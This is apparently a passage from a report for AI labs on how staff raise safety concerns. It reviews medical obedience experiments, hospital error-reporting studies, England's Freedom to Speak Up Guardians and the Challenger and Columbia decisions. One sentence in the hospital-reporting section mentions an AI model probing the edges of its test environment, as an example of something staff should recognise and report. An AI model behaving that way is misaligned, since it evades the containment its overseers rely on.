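Rank and Jacobson tried a similar telephone order on 18 nurses in 1977 and got nearly the opposite result, with only two preparing to give the overdose. This time the caller used the name of a doctor the nurses knew, the drug was Valium, and the nurses could talk to colleagues before acting.

Hofling's nurses could see that the order contradicted the label, but they could not tell whether the doctor had a good reason for it. They had never used Astroten, which the researchers had invented, and they had nobody nearby to ask. The nurses in the 1977 study knew what too much Valium does to a patient and could check with a colleague if they were unsure. It is also easier to refuse a doctor when another nurse agrees that the dose is wrong.

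Being able to check probably made much of the difference, but the experiment can't prove it because Rank and Jacobson changed three things at once and studied only 18 nurses. The familiar name might have made the nurses more obedient, since they had less reason to doubt the caller, or more willing to object, since people may find it easier to question a doctor they know.

Ruth is closer to Hofling's nurses. When her manager says the lawyers have exempted the model, she can see that this fits badly with the published rule. But she can't see the test results, so she can't rule out that the lawyers knew something she doesn't. If she had the results and somebody independent to consult, she would be more like the nurses in 1977.

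### When the senior invites questions

Most later researchers used simulations in which a mannequin or a machine stood in for the patient, and an actor or a colleague secretly working with the researchers played the senior.

In *Influence of Surgeon Behavior on Trainee Willingness to Speak Up* (2014), Barzallo Salazar, Minkoff and colleagues randomly divided 55 medical students into two groups. The students practised burning tissue and then cutting it on a surgical simulator, and each then assisted a senior surgeon in a simulated keyhole operation. The surgeon encouraged 28 of them to speak up, with remarks like "Your opinion is important," and discouraged the other 27, with remarks like "Do what I say. Save questions for next time." Later the surgeon told every student to cut without burning first. In the encouraged group, 23 students (82%) questioned the instruction and didn't cut, compared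 with 8 (30%) in the discouraged group.

A few sentences made a very large difference. But the trial had no group whose surgeon neither invited nor discouraged questions, so we can't tell whether the invitation helped, the rebuke silenced people, or both. An executive who is already polite can't tell from these results how much asking for objections would help.

In other trials, the senior's behaviour seemed to matter less. Sydor, Bould and colleagues (2013), in *Challenging authority during a life-threatening crisis*, had a supervisor order anaesthesia trainees to give blood to a patient who had refused transfusions under any circumstances for religious reasons. Most of the trainees complied, and in teams set up without a strong hierarchy, most didn't even question the order.

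*Power and conflict* (Friedman, Hayter and colleagues, 2015) randomly assigned 34 trainees to work with a consultant anaesthetist who was either strict and excluding or open and inclusive. As the patient's airway failed, the consultant made clearly wrong decisions that gave each trainee four chances to object. The researchers scored the objections on a scale up to 6, with lower scores for questions and suggestions and the highest for direct challenges. The highest median score was 3.0 with the strict consultant and 3.5 with the open one.

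If the consultant's manner made no difference, a gap at least that large would still turn up about 6% of the time, just above the usual 5% threshold. The trial was too small to rule out a modest benefit from an open manner. The low scores in both groups are more worrying, because even with an open consultant, the typical trainee did not get as far as a direct challenge.

The two trials may conflict less than they seem to. A medical student who stopped and asked "Shouldn't we burn it first?" counted as a success in the surgical trial, but a similar question would have earned a low mark in the airway trial. The surgeon told students whether he wanted to hear from them, while the consultant conveyed it through manner. The students had also just learned the two steps, so they had good reason to think the surgeon was wrong.

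Qualified teams also follow wrong orders. Delaloye, Tobler and colleagues (2017), in *Errors During Resuscitation*, filmed 48 teams treating a simulated infant with a dangerously fast heartbeat. Partway through, an actor playing a senior physician came in and ordered the wrong dose of a heart drug, by the wrong method. Half of the teams followed the order. They did so more often when they challenged it weakly and when the actor behaved more hierarchically. The researchers did not randomise the actor's manner, so the actor may have become more domineering because a team gave in easily. The share of teams that followed the order also differed between study sites, so local habits may matter.

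In another set of 39 simulated teams, Burtscher and colleagues (2020) found that hierarchy and leadership had no significant effect on how often nurses spoke up.

### Teaching juniors to object

The best-known technique for juniors is the two-challenge rule, which medicine borrowed from cockpit training. It goes roughly like this:

1. Say what you have noticed and why it worries you ("advocacy"), then ask for the other person's reasoning ("inquiry").
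2. If the person ignores you or gives a poor answer, raise the concern a second time.
3. If that fails too, go to someone else with authority or act to stop the danger.

Asking for the senior's reasons makes the challenge less insulting, and the junior may learn that those reasons are good. Ruth could tell her manager that doubtful cases go to the Safety Advisory Group under the framework, and ask what led the lawyers to a different view. Asking is also an easy way to start verifying the claim.

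In 2009 Pian-Smith and colleagues taught anaesthesia trainees the two-challenge rule and watched them in simulated cases before and after the lesson. The trainees challenged senior doctors more often and more effectively afterwards. Some of that improvement may have come from practice or from knowing what the teachers wanted.

*Speaking Up Against Hierarchy* (Da Silva, Peisachovich and colleagues, 2020) reports a randomised trial in which 83 nursing students learned a rule for challenging a superior. One group read a case on paper and slides explaining the rule, while the other practised it in an interactive video. Each student then took part in a simulation where an actor playing a senior nurse gave them wrong information about where to place an injection. In the video group, 36 of 44 students (82%) used the rule correctly, compared with 15 of 39 (38%) in the reading group.

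So practising seems to work much better than reading, at least for nursing students facing a fairly cooperative senior. The actor corrected the mistake after two challenges, which real superiors don't always do. The trial measured whether students used the technique they had just studied, but some people may object well without it.

Training in how to challenge a supervisor also helped anaesthesia residents, who are qualified doctors training in the specialty. *Challenging authority during an emergency* (Friedman, Perelman and colleagues, 2017) found that residents who had this training did better in a simulated emergency than those who had received only general teamwork training.

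Raemer and colleagues (2016), in *Improving Anesthesiologists' Ability to Speak Up in the Operating Room*, tested a 50-minute workshop on speaking up with 71 experienced, practising anaesthesiologists from five Boston institutions. Thirty-five took the workshop before a simulation, and the other 36 took it afterwards. The simulation contained three problems, one each caused by a surgeon, a nurse and a fellow anaesthesiologist. The workshop made no statistically significant difference to how the doctors responded to any of them.

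When asked what had held them back, the doctors most often mentioned uncertainty about the issue. They also cited respect for the other person's experience and the repercussions they expected. Things that helped included being certain about the consequences of speaking up and having a second opinion. Training in how to object doesn't provide a second opinion or establish whether there is a problem, which may be partly why this workshop failed.

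A writing task also had no effect on whether students challenged a superior. Violato, Witschen and colleagues (2021), in *A behavioural study of obedience in health professional students*, asked some students to write about how obedience can cause medical errors and what they would do to prevent one. The others wrote about an unrelated topic, such as a summer holiday. A week later, each student helped an actor playing a senior doctor who repeatedly failed to put a breathing tube into a patient whose oxygen was dropping. Of the 59 students, 38 (64%) challenged the doctor directly.

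The presence of a family member did matter, but it had the opposite effect from the one the researchers expected. In half of the simulations, an actor played the patient's distraught sister, who was meant to overload the students and make them more obedient. Among the 40 respiratory therapy students, 17 of 20 challenged the doctor when the sister was there and only 6 of 20 when she wasn't. Her distress may have made the danger harder to ignore, and she may also have given hesitant students someone to side with.

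### Hinting instead of objecting

On average, the 21 students who never challenged the doctor directly offered four suggestions or questions and read out the patient's oxygen level five times, while the students who did challenge him averaged three of each. One student told the doctor that a level of 74%, which is dangerously low, was "a little low". Violato and colleagues concluded that all the students had realised the patient was in danger, but that many were trying to avoid conflict.

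The actor gave students who pressed him the same reply, "It's ultimately my responsibility for what happens here". All 21 students who never directly challenged him heard it, and a few of them backed away from the bed. But 28 others challenged him after hearing it, some by answering that they were responsible for the patient too. OpenAI's staff get a similar message from its Preparedness Framework, which lets the chief executive accept any remaining risk. Having a clear decision-maker has advantages, but employees might also take it as permission to stop objecting.

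In *Facing hierarchy*, Garber, Posner and colleagues (2022) interviewed eight obstetric residents after a simulated labour. The baby's heart trace showed that an urgent caesarean was needed, but the supervisor refused to act. Some residents only reported the readings and felt they had done their duty. Others chose and framed the facts so that the supervisor would reach the right decision independently, but avoided phrases like "this baby might die". The boldest were ready to confront the supervisor or go ahead with the operation.

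When hints failed, some residents told themselves that the case was less urgent than they had thought, or that it was now the supervisor's responsibility. Others looked for allies. One pointed out that a real ward would also have had a charge nurse to bring in.

A larger set of obstetric simulations shows how varied hints can be. In Taylor, Columbus and colleagues (2024), *The patient is awake and we need to stay calm*, 13 obstetricians secretly agreed to make five errors each in front of nurses, midwives and other doctors. The errors included asking for a drug that is unsafe for people with asthma and leaving in the middle of an emergency. The researchers saw very few direct challenges. The right-hand column below gives invented equivalents for an AI lab.

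| Kind of hint | On the delivery ward | At an AI lab |
|---|---|---|
| Admitting discomfort | Asking the doctor to take over a procedure because "I don't feel comfortable" | "I'd be nervous about signing this off myself." |
| Asking as a learner | Asking about a decision "for my own learning" | "Just so I understand, which updates need a review?" |
| Stating a fact | Remarking that the baby's heart rate has been at 60 for three minutes | "The monitors were off during Tuesday's run." |
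| Preparing for another decision | Getting the pack ready for a caesarean | Drafting a submission to the review body, just in case |

Taylor and colleagues argue that hinting can be a reasonable way to object. The patient was awake, and open disagreement might have frightened her or cost the team her trust. Hints are also safer for the junior. One resident compared a direct challenge to swearing at your parents. And hints sometimes work. A family doctor recalled that hearing a nurse read out a heart rate had been enough to make the doctor stop waiting and act. The researchers therefore suggest teaching seniors to notice hints, instead of only teaching juniors to be blunt.

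They are right that seniors should listen better, but their simulations also show how easily a hint gets lost. The obstetricians made mistakes on purpose and expected objections, yet they understood many of the hints only in the discussion afterwards. A doctor who was tired, busy and sincerely mistaken would probably have caught fewer. One nurse described a real case in which the team never picked up her cues.

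A hint also doesn't oblige anyone to answer, so it falls short of a challenge. Hinting makes the most sense early, while there is still time to try something else. Ruth could ask her manager a learner's question on Monday, letting the manager correct the statement without embarrassment. If she is still only hinting on Wednesday night, the model will probably ship.

*Maybe I'm not that approachable* (Pack, Columbus and colleagues, 2022) covers the same simulations from the leaders' side. The obstetricians were surprised by how little resistance they met. "Nobody from the team questioned the ridiculousness that I was doing," said one. Many had assumed that they were approachable because they were civil, but their colleagues found it easier to approach doctors who also spent time on the ward, thought aloud when they were unsure, and talked through what had happened afterwards. This evidence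 comes from interviews at one hospital, and nobody has shown from these simulations that the habits produce more objections, though a lab director could try them with very little effort.

### Training staff or changing leaders

The best results from changing the senior's behaviour and from training juniors were similar in size. Encouragement from the senior was associated with a difference of 52 percentage points among medical students, and interactive practice with a difference of 43 points among nursing students. But the two results measured different things, and both groups faced errors they had learned to recognise. Among people further along in their careers, a senior's open manner helped at most a little in the airway trial, and one workshop had no detectable effect. None of these trials compared the two approaches directly.

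Violato and colleagues say programmes to get clinicians to speak up have had inconsistent results, and Taylor and colleagues call them largely unsuccessful. Taylor and colleagues' judgement is a little harsh, because the two trials that taught people specifically how to challenge a senior, and compared them with people prepared differently, both found a benefit. A lab that wants to train its staff should probably have them rehearse particular sentences, not just tell them that speaking up matters.

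Even so, it seems wiser to start with the leaders. An executive can invite objections from everyone in the room with one sentence, while each trained employee has to find the courage to object every time. Training juniors also leaves the risk with the people who have the least power. But starting with leaders depends on their wanting to hear objections, and an executive who is knowingly misleading staff has good reason not to ask for them. Staff would then need the training, though training alone would not be enough.

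### From the operating theatre to an AI lab

Nearly everyone in these studies was in a simulation, except for Hofling's nurses and those of Rank and Jacobson. With no career at stake, they may have been bolder than they would be at work. But they also had very little time to object. In the breathing-tube experiment, the average simulation lasted about a minute and a half. Ruth has three days to reread the rule, ask a friend and write a careful email. That should make objecting easier, though it also gives her longer to worry about how it might affect her performance review.

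The trials were also small. Most had fewer than a hundred people, and some had only a few dozen. Small trials often miss modest effects and tend to exaggerate the ones they find, so telling employees that their opinion is important is unlikely to produce a rise from 30% to 82%.

Researchers mostly measured whether juniors objected, not whether a real senior would have changed the decision. Many of the actors playing seniors had instructions to continue even if the junior objected. The two OpenAI employees who emailed executives about monitoring did what these programmes try to teach, but the executives still prioritised the schedule.

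An even bigger difference is that the juniors in these trials, unlike Ruth, could usually see the error for themselves. In a trial closer to her problem, a senior would say that a test result the juniors hadn't seen was clear, and only half of them would be allowed to look it up. Of the studies here, Rank and Jacobson's study of 18 nurses comes closest to this, but it is almost fifty years old.

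## Hospital field studies of speaking up and error reporting

On a working ward, unlike in a simulation, a mistake can kill a patient and an objection can damage a nurse's career. Researchers can't script mistakes there, so they have to count the ones that staff report or that somebody finds in the records. The best-known study of this kind shows how misleading such a count can be.

### More errors on the better-led wards

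In the early 1990s Amy Edmondson, a Harvard researcher, joined a team that was counting drug errors in hospitals. She expected well-led units to make fewer errors. Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* summarises her 1996 paper, which covered eight randomly selected units in two urban teaching hospitals. For six months, trained investigators read patients' charts daily, visited the units and collected confidential written reports. They counted errors that had harmed patients or could have, and the units' rates ranged from 2.3 to 23.7 per thousand patient days. Edmondson also surveyed 289 nurses, doctors and pharmacists about how their units worked, and 159 replied.

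Units whose staff thought their nurse manager coached them better tended to have higher error rates, with a correlation of 0.74. The correlations were almost the same for relationships within the unit and for how well staff thought the unit performed.

Sicker patients did not explain the link, which became slightly stronger when Edmondson allowed for the severity of their illness. She concluded that staff in the well-led units were more willing to report errors. The best evidence for this is that the manager's coaching had a correlation of 0.79 with errors the investigators knew about only from voluntary reports, but 0.31, which could easily be chance, with errors they also found in the charts. If the well-led units had been making far more mistakes, the charts should have shown it too. Those units also had no more unpreventable drug reactions than the others, and staff have little reason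 to hide such reactions.

A second researcher, who had seen neither the survey nor the error counts, observed all eight units and ranked them by how openly staff discussed mistakes. His ranking closely matched the error rates, with one clear exception. In the most authoritarian unit, a nurse who had hurt a patient said the manager had made her feel "on trial". Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* describes managers in the open units who often wore scrubs and discussed their own mistakes with staff.

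Edmondson told the magazine that such differences appear between units of the same hospital and depend on particular doctors and nurse managers. If AI labs are similar, a company-wide score for psychological safety could hide a team where nobody dares to object.

Edmondson only speculated that good teams make fewer errors, although people often retell this study as proof that they report more but make fewer. She treated the claim as speculation because actual errors were "confounded inextricably" with detected ones. Her survey also directly measured willingness to report, but its correlation with the error rate was only 0.55, too weak to rule out chance with eight units.

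### Why a count of reports misleads

The number of reports equals the number of errors multiplied by the share of them that people report. Someone who sees only the number of reports can't work out either of the other two. Suppose two wards have these figures in one month:

| | Ward A | Ward B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | 20 | 40 |
| Share that staff report | 80% | 10% |
| Reports | 16 | 4 |

1. The hospital's director sees only the last row and concludes that Ward A is four times as dangerous. In fact it has half as many errors.
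2. The director reprimands Ward A and praises Ward B. Staff on both wards learn that reporting brings trouble.
3. Ward B gets a new manager, who thanks people for reporting. Errors fall to 30 a month and staff report 40% of them, so the director now sees 12 reports. The ward has a quarter fewer errors, but its count has tripled.

To separate the two causes, the director needs a source that doesn't depend on anyone's willingness to report. If reviewers had read Ward B's records in the first month and found all 40 errors, the director could have seen that staff were reporting only 4 of them, or a tenth. Reviewers also miss errors that nobody wrote down, so the true share may be lower.

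An AI executive might tell staff that the company received only four safety concerns this quarter. Even if that is accurate, employees couldn't tell from it whether little had gone wrong or few people had dared to report a concern.

### How much harm goes unreported

The inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services has twice compared hospitals' incident reports with patients' records nationally. Reviewers identified harm to patients on Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people, and investigators then checked whether the hospitals' own systems had recorded it. The first comparison, *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), estimated that the systems had recorded 14% of the harm.

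HHS OIG's 2025 update, *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, started with 299 cases of harm among 770 patients who had left hospital in October 2018, according to Advisory Board's *Hospitals overlook almost half of patient harm events* (2025). Hospitals answered questions about 266 of these cases. They had missed 49% of the 266, and it was unclear whether they had recorded another 16%, leaving about 35% that they had clearly recorded.

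In a companion memo, HHS OIG compared the 49% with the 86% that hospitals had missed in the earlier study. The drop probably reflects a real improvement, but some of it may come from a broader count, since the newer figure includes surveillance systems other than incident reports.

Federal or state rules required hospitals to report 15 of the 94 recorded cases to outside authorities, but they reported only 5, according to HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*. HHS OIG's *Adverse Events* notes that hospitals investigated few of the cases they recorded, and that even fewer led to safety improvements. So even if an employee can report a problem easily and safely, the organization may not pass the report on, investigate it or act on it.

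Some harm goes unreported because staff don't recognize it, not because they are afraid. In 46% of the unrecorded cases, staff had not thought of the event as harm, according to Open Minds' *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half Of Patient Harm Events Among Medicare Beneficiaries*. Similarly, some nurses in Hofling's experiment never noticed that the dose was too high. Staff at an AI lab may mistake a model's probing of the edges of its test environment for an ordinary bug, so a list of examples of what to report might help them as much as a promise of protection.

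### Status, and leaders who ask

Nembhard and Edmondson (2006), in *Making it safe*, studied how rank affects psychological safety by surveying staff in 23 newborn intensive care units in the United States and Canada. Of the people they contacted, 1,440 (46%) replied, including 998 nurses, 131 respiratory therapists and 100 doctors. Staff used a seven-point scale to rate, for example, whether members of the unit could bring up problems and tough issues.

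Doctors felt safest, followed by nurses and then respiratory therapists. The gap varied between units, and in some the professions felt similarly safe. The gap was smaller where doctors showed what Nembhard and Edmondson call leader inclusiveness, meaning words and deeds that invite and show appreciation for other people's contributions.

They measured inclusiveness by asking the nurses, therapists and other non-doctors, because high-status people may rate themselves as inclusive even when others would not. Obstetricians in the simulations by Pack and colleagues made roughly this mistake when they assumed that being civil made them approachable. For the same reason, a lab should ask its engineers whether its executives welcome objections.

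| What Nembhard and Edmondson compared across the 23 units | Coefficient | Could it be chance? |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusiveness and psychological safety | 0.53 | Very unlikely |
| Inclusiveness and engagement in quality improvement | 0.41 | Unlikely |
| The same, allowing for psychological safety | 0.11 | Easily |
| Psychological safety and engagement, allowing for inclusiveness | 0.57 | Fairly unlikely |

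The first coefficient means that a unit's average psychological safety was about half a point higher where staff rated the doctors one point more inclusive. Differences in inclusiveness accounted for 55% of the variation in psychological safety between units. The last two rows fit the idea that inclusive doctors make staff feel safer, and that staff who feel safer then join in improving care.

All of these measures came from the same questionnaire at roughly the same time, so a nurse who was happy at work may have given high marks for everything. Staff who speak up a lot may also make their doctors more inclusive. "Engagement" here means enthusiasm for improvement projects. Nembhard and Edmondson did not measure whether anyone corrected a doctor or whether the doctor listened.

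Jones, Maben and colleagues (2022), in *Implementation of 'Freedom to Speak Up Guardians'*, reviewed 34 papers on attempts to get more healthcare staff to speak up. They found the research piecemeal and its impact limited. Researchers rarely built on earlier studies and often repeated their flaws. Many designed sensible communication training but overlooked how hierarchy and relationships at work can cancel its effects. This may be why rehearsing a challenge worked so well for nursing students in a simulation, who didn't have to keep working with the senior nurse afterwards.

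### England's Freedom to Speak Up Guardians

England has tried something close to an ombudsperson throughout its National Health Service (NHS). In the late 2000s, concerns about poor care and high death rates at Stafford Hospital came to light. *Openness in the NHS* notes that many employees had known about the problems. Sir Robert Francis, a barrister, led two inquiries into the hospital and then a wider review, *Freedom to Speak Up* (2015). According to *Senior stakeholder views on policies to foster a culture of openness*, his work suggested that NHS staff kept quiet because they feared repercussions and thought speaking up was futile.

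As a result of Francis's review, each NHS trust (an organisation that runs hospitals or other health services) had to have a Freedom to Speak Up Guardian from October 2016. Workers can go to the guardian in confidence about anything that gets in the way of good care. The guardian tries to get them a proper and timely response and makes sure they hear the outcome, but managers still decide what to do. Guardians are less neutral than a classic ombudsperson because part of their job is to support the person who speaks up. Their independence is also limited because the trust appoints them.

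The National Guardian's Office trained and supported the guardians, who numbered more than 1,500 by 2026. Cases rose from 7,087 in 2017/18 to 38,158 in 2024/25, according to the office's last yearly report, *Annual Report April 2025* (2026). Guardians received 18,113 cases between April and September 2025, about the same number as in those months a year earlier.

Most of these cases had little to do with clinical decisions. About 42% involved inappropriate attitudes or behaviour, 39% the safety or wellbeing of workers, and 18% bullying or harassment. Only 17% (3,083 cases) concerned patient safety or the quality of care, or about two per guardian in six months. An AI lab that hires an ombudsperson to hear doubts about model tests should also expect a lot of complaints about managers.

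The office took the steady total as a sign that workers were still willing to raise concerns. But as on the two invented wards, the total could also stay steady if willingness fell while problems grew. The 2025 NHS staff survey suggests this may have happened. Its score for speaking up fell from 6.45 to 6.37 out of 10, the lowest in five years. The score fell especially sharply among nurses and midwives, but held roughly steady in ambulance trusts.

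| Type of concern | Staff who feel safe raising it | Staff who think their organisation would act |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe clinical practice | 71.1% | 55.5% |
| Any concern | 61.5% | 47.6% |

So nine years after the guardian role began, more NHS staff doubted that speaking up would lead to action than felt unsafe speaking up. Confidence might have fallen further without guardians, so the survey doesn't show that they have failed. Every trust had to appoint one at the same time, which left no similar hospitals for comparison. The answers are also self-reports, and people are poor at predicting how they would behave in front of an angry superior.

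### Retaliation and feedback

Guardians recorded signs of detriment, meaning harm to workers because they had spoken up, in 475 of the 18,113 cases, or 2.6%. This is not a reliable estimate of the risk of retaliation, because a manager may take revenge months later and the worker may not go back to the guardian. The office's review of temporary staff found that many feared losing future shifts or placements, a form of retaliation that would be hard to prove. The figure also leaves out the most frightened people, who never open a case. It includes many complaints that threatened nobody powerful, so the risk could be much higher for someone who disputes what a chief executive said.

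Of the 5,304 workers who gave feedback, 74.1% said they would speak up again. The feedback covers fewer than a third of cases, though, and workers who were disappointed may have been less likely to reply.

The published figures don't show whether any concern turned out to be right. If a nurse told her guardian that the hospital's director had given staff a false infection rate, the guardian could file the case under patient safety, adding one to the national total. That total wouldn't show whether the rate was false or whether the director corrected it. The office could have found out much more by publishing how many concerns investigations confirmed and what changed as a result.

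### What anonymity gains and loses

About one case in eight (2,217 in total) reached the guardians anonymously. Anonymity is most useful to people who would otherwise say nothing, though the figures don't show how many of these cases came from such people. It also works better for concerns that others can check without knowing who raised them. Anybody can go and see whether a ward's alarm is off, but an investigator who reads that a consultant dismisses nurses' worries will want to know when this happened, who was there and what exactly the consultant said.

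When someone raises a concern anonymously, a guardian usually can't ask them those questions, tell them what happened or check later whether they faced retaliation. Two-way channels like the one Anthropic uses solve part of this, if the person logs in again.

The lost feedback matters because doubts about follow-up are common. In the staff survey, about 29% did not say they felt safe raising concerns about unsafe practice, and about 45% did not say they trusted their organisation to address such concerns. Anonymity can help the first group, but it doesn't reassure the second, and it can reduce their trust if they never learn that their report led to a change.

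The other seven in eight cases were not anonymous. A guardian who knows someone's name can keep it from managers and still ask that person questions and give feedback. The person has to trust the guardian, so a lab should probably offer both confidential and anonymous reporting.

### What the independent evaluation found

Jones and colleagues interviewed 87 guardians by telephone, then spent three months at each of six trusts. There they watched guardians at work for about 240 hours in total and interviewed senior leaders, union representatives and workers who had spoken up.

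The researchers found that guardians' jobs varied widely. Some worked full time with their own resources, while others had no resources and very little time alongside another job. Most trusts had chosen to invest as little as possible and had underestimated how many workers needed help, particularly with bullying. Guardians who were short of time dealt with cases as they came in and neglected to look for patterns across them. Many found the job so stressful that their health suffered.

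The people Jones and colleagues interviewed may have been unusually keen on the idea, and the fieldwork took place in the role's early years. But James and West's *Future of F2SU* reports similar findings on time, resources and support from research done almost nine years after the role began. A survey of guardians in Gowpen's *The future of Freedom to Speak Up* (2026) also found a gap between the support they were supposed to get and what they received.

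Trusts benefited more from their guardians when leaders were curious about what staff were telling them. These leaders kept analysing the concerns and compared them with other data. Jones and colleagues recommended that trusts consider giving each guardian a full-time post, a budget, somewhere to work and psychological support. They also wanted a standard national system for recording concerns, because guardians had too much discretion over how to count them. They warned trusts not to judge their culture by the number of concerns alone.

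The evaluation couldn't establish whether guardians make hospitals safer. Jones and colleagues thought comparing guardians' performance between trusts was pointless because the jobs differed so much. Their study is more useful as a warning to companies that an ombudsperson with half a day a week and no budget will probably struggle, however good the written policy is.

### The end of the National Guardian's Office

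In July 2025 a review of patient safety by Penny Dash recommended closing the National Guardian's Office. The government agreed but kept the guardians. *Freedom to Speak Up Guardian role will remain part of NHS* (National Guardian's Office, 2025) confirmed that the role would stay in the standard NHS contract for 2026/27. After a consultation in early 2026, the office closed on 30 June. NHS England, the body that runs the health service, took over its training, data collection and support for guardians. NHS England's *The future of Freedom to Speak Up* also lists what would end, including the public register of guardians and the office's reviews of where speaking up was going wrong.

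Dash recommended a move to "streamline functions relating to staff voice", as quoted by the charity Patient Safety Learning (2026). Under the new arrangement, trusts have more of the responsibility, and NHS England can combine what guardians hear with its other information on staff and safety. Many respondents to the consultation felt that the office's reviews hadn't yet had their intended impact. Some welcomed the extra authority that NHS England would bring to supporting guardians.

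Opponents of the takeover worried about independence. In a *Health Service Journal* report summarised by Patient Safety Learning, experts warned that it would have a "chilling effect" on staff. During the consultation, some people feared that guardians would be reluctant to seek advice from a regulator. NHS England promised to keep its confidential support for guardians separate from the part of the organisation that receives whistleblowers' reports.

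The old office wasn't fully independent either. NHS England and the Care Quality Commission, which inspects hospitals, paid for it jointly, and James and West point out that it was legally part of the commission. But it could publish criticism under its own name, and its final report highlighted the fall in staff survey results. That ability alone may justify keeping a separate office with a small budget.

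The change in who submits the figures could matter more than the change of management. Guardians used to send their numbers to the office every quarter. They still produce the numbers, but trusts are now responsible for submitting them, so each organisation reports how many concerns its own staff have raised about it. NHS England has also paused the national collection for family doctors and independent providers. The next total may therefore be lower even if just as many people speak up.

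The decision to close the National Guardian's Office has remained contested. In September 2026, *The Health Bill*, by the Liberal Democrat MP Tessa Munt, listed an amendment she had sponsored to re-establish the office. The following month, ministers abandoned plans to abolish two other health bodies. They kept Healthwatch England, which represents patients (Patient Safety Learning, *Yvette Cooper drops plans to abolish Healthwatch after outcry*, 2026), and preserved the legal status of the body that investigates safety failures in the health service (Department of Health and Social Care, *Health Bill*, 2026). Both bodies still existed at that point, but the National Guardian's Office had closed almost four months earlier.

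## Dissent and error reporting in spaceflight, aviation and nuclear power

An inquiry into a major accident can summon the people involved and read their paperwork, whereas hospital researchers mostly have to guess what staff knew but did not say. One of the most thorough inquiries followed the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board.

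### The night before Challenger

Morton Thiokol made the shuttle's booster rockets. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between the rockets' segments, and hot gas had leaked past a seal on several earlier flights. On the afternoon before the launch, Thiokol's engineers heard that the night would be freezing, and they feared that the cold would stiffen the rubber and make it seal too slowly.

The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident reconstructed what happened next, in Florida time.

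1. At 5:45 pm the engineers explained their worry by phone to managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which was responsible for the boosters. Judson Lovingood, a deputy manager there, took them to be recommending a delay. He suggested warning Arnold Aldrich, who ran the shuttle programme. Lovingood's boss, Stanley Reinartz, decided not to.
2. In a second call, at 8:45 pm, Thiokol advised against launching with the O-rings below 53°F (12°C), the coldest on any previous flight. The forecast for launch time was about 26°F (−3°C). George Hardy of Marshall said he was "appalled" by the advice, but that he wouldn't launch against it. Lawrence Mulloy, NASA's booster manager, disputed the engineers' reading of the data.
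3. Thiokol asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch. Jerald Mason, a senior vice-president, then told Robert Lund, who was in charge of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat.
4. Four managers, including Lund, settled the matter without the engineers. At about 11 pm Thiokol told NASA that it now recommended launching. Reinartz asked whether anyone on the line disagreed, and nobody spoke.
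5. Hardy asked for the recommendation in writing, and Thiokol faxed a signed page.

Half an hour later, Reinartz and Mulloy phoned Aldrich about the ships that were supposed to recover the boosters. They didn't mention the O-rings. Aldrich, the launch director and NASA's head of space flight all testified that they had never heard of Thiokol's objection.

At 5 am, William Lucas, Marshall's director, heard from his managers that some people at Thiokol had been worried about the weather, that everyone had discussed it thoroughly and that Thiokol recommended launching. He saw the fax, which was genuine but didn't mention that nearly all the engineers had opposed the launch. Lucas said he would have objected if he had known. He said this after seven people had died, so hindsight may have influenced him, but the commission also thought a launch that day "highly unlikely" if the people deciding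 had known all the facts.

An AI executive who receives a one-page approval from a review body could be in Lucas's position. Asking who disagreed and then phoning one of the dissenters would take ten minutes.

Mulloy told the commission that everybody had known about the O-ring problem and that it was in the flight's readiness records. The commission checked several inches of paperwork for that flight and found no mention of it. Mulloy had also waived a formal launch constraint on the seals for six flights in a row without the senior officials knowing. He maintained that the night's argument was a matter for his own level because it broke no launch rule.

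The engineers did most of what the medical trainers in the previous experiments try to teach. They objected early, to the right people, more than once and with charts. Their objection went no further than the managers it contradicted. Boisjoly didn't repeat it when Reinartz asked for dissent, and said later that he had done all he could and that the decision was management's.

The engineers also had little proof. When NASA asked Boisjoly to quantify the danger, he couldn't, and gas had also leaked past a seal on a warm day. Lund recalled that Thiokol normally had to show it was ready to fly, but that evening "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready". In *The Challenger Launch Decision*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan later argued that staff at both NASA and Thiokol had gradually come to accept O-ring damage as normal, and that the managers mostly followed their rules. If so, replacing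 a few managers would not have helped much.

### Columbia and the missing pictures

On 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam hit the left wing of the shuttle Columbia soon after launch. Engineers couldn't tell from the launch film how badly the foam had damaged the wing, so they wanted the military to photograph the shuttle in orbit. The investigation board counted three requests for photographs and at least eight "missed opportunities" to discover the damage, according to the text published by Spaceflight Now.

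One request for pictures reached the Department of Defense. Linda Ham, who chaired the mission management team, asked colleagues who had a requirement for them, but she didn't ask the engineers assessing the damage. When none of the people she asked could name anyone, she had the request stopped. Rodney Rocha, who helped lead those engineers, had sent his request through the engineering department, so mission managers assumed the pictures were desirable but not essential. He then wrote an email calling the refusal wrong and bordering on irresponsible. He showed it to a colleague but never sent it to the managers, because he didn't want to bypass the chain of command.

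Columbia broke apart on its way home on 1 February, killing its seven astronauts. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Decision Making at NASA* found that managers had in effect required the engineers to prove the shuttle unsafe. Thiokol's engineers had faced the same demand seventeen years earlier. The Columbia engineers could not get the pictures without evidence of damage, and they needed the pictures to provide that evidence. The board also concluded that a rescue by another shuttle would have been risky but feasible if NASA had understood the damage early enough.

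Ruth's difficulty is closer to Rocha's on Columbia than to Boisjoly's on Challenger. Boisjoly had seen the soot on the used boosters himself. Rocha had good reason to worry but couldn't get the fact that would settle the question, because the people who could obtain it wanted evidence of a problem first. A lab makes the same mistake when it demands evidence of a problem before it releases a test result.

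### NASA's technical authority and formal dissent

The board told NASA to create an engineering authority funded directly by headquarters, with no responsibility for cost or schedule. Hyde, Trenkle and Leitner (2023) report in *Technical Authority and Formal Dissent* that NASA first appointed independent "warrant holders", then moved to a system much like the one its Goddard centre already had. In this system, project managers run the project, while engineering and safety staff have their own chains of command and funding. Doctors have a third chain for health matters. All three chains lead to NASA's administrator.

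These chains also carry formal dissents, which anyone can file regardless of seniority:

1. An engineer who disagrees with a coming decision first raises it with the project's lead engineer, a branch head or a safety officer, who tries to settle it there.
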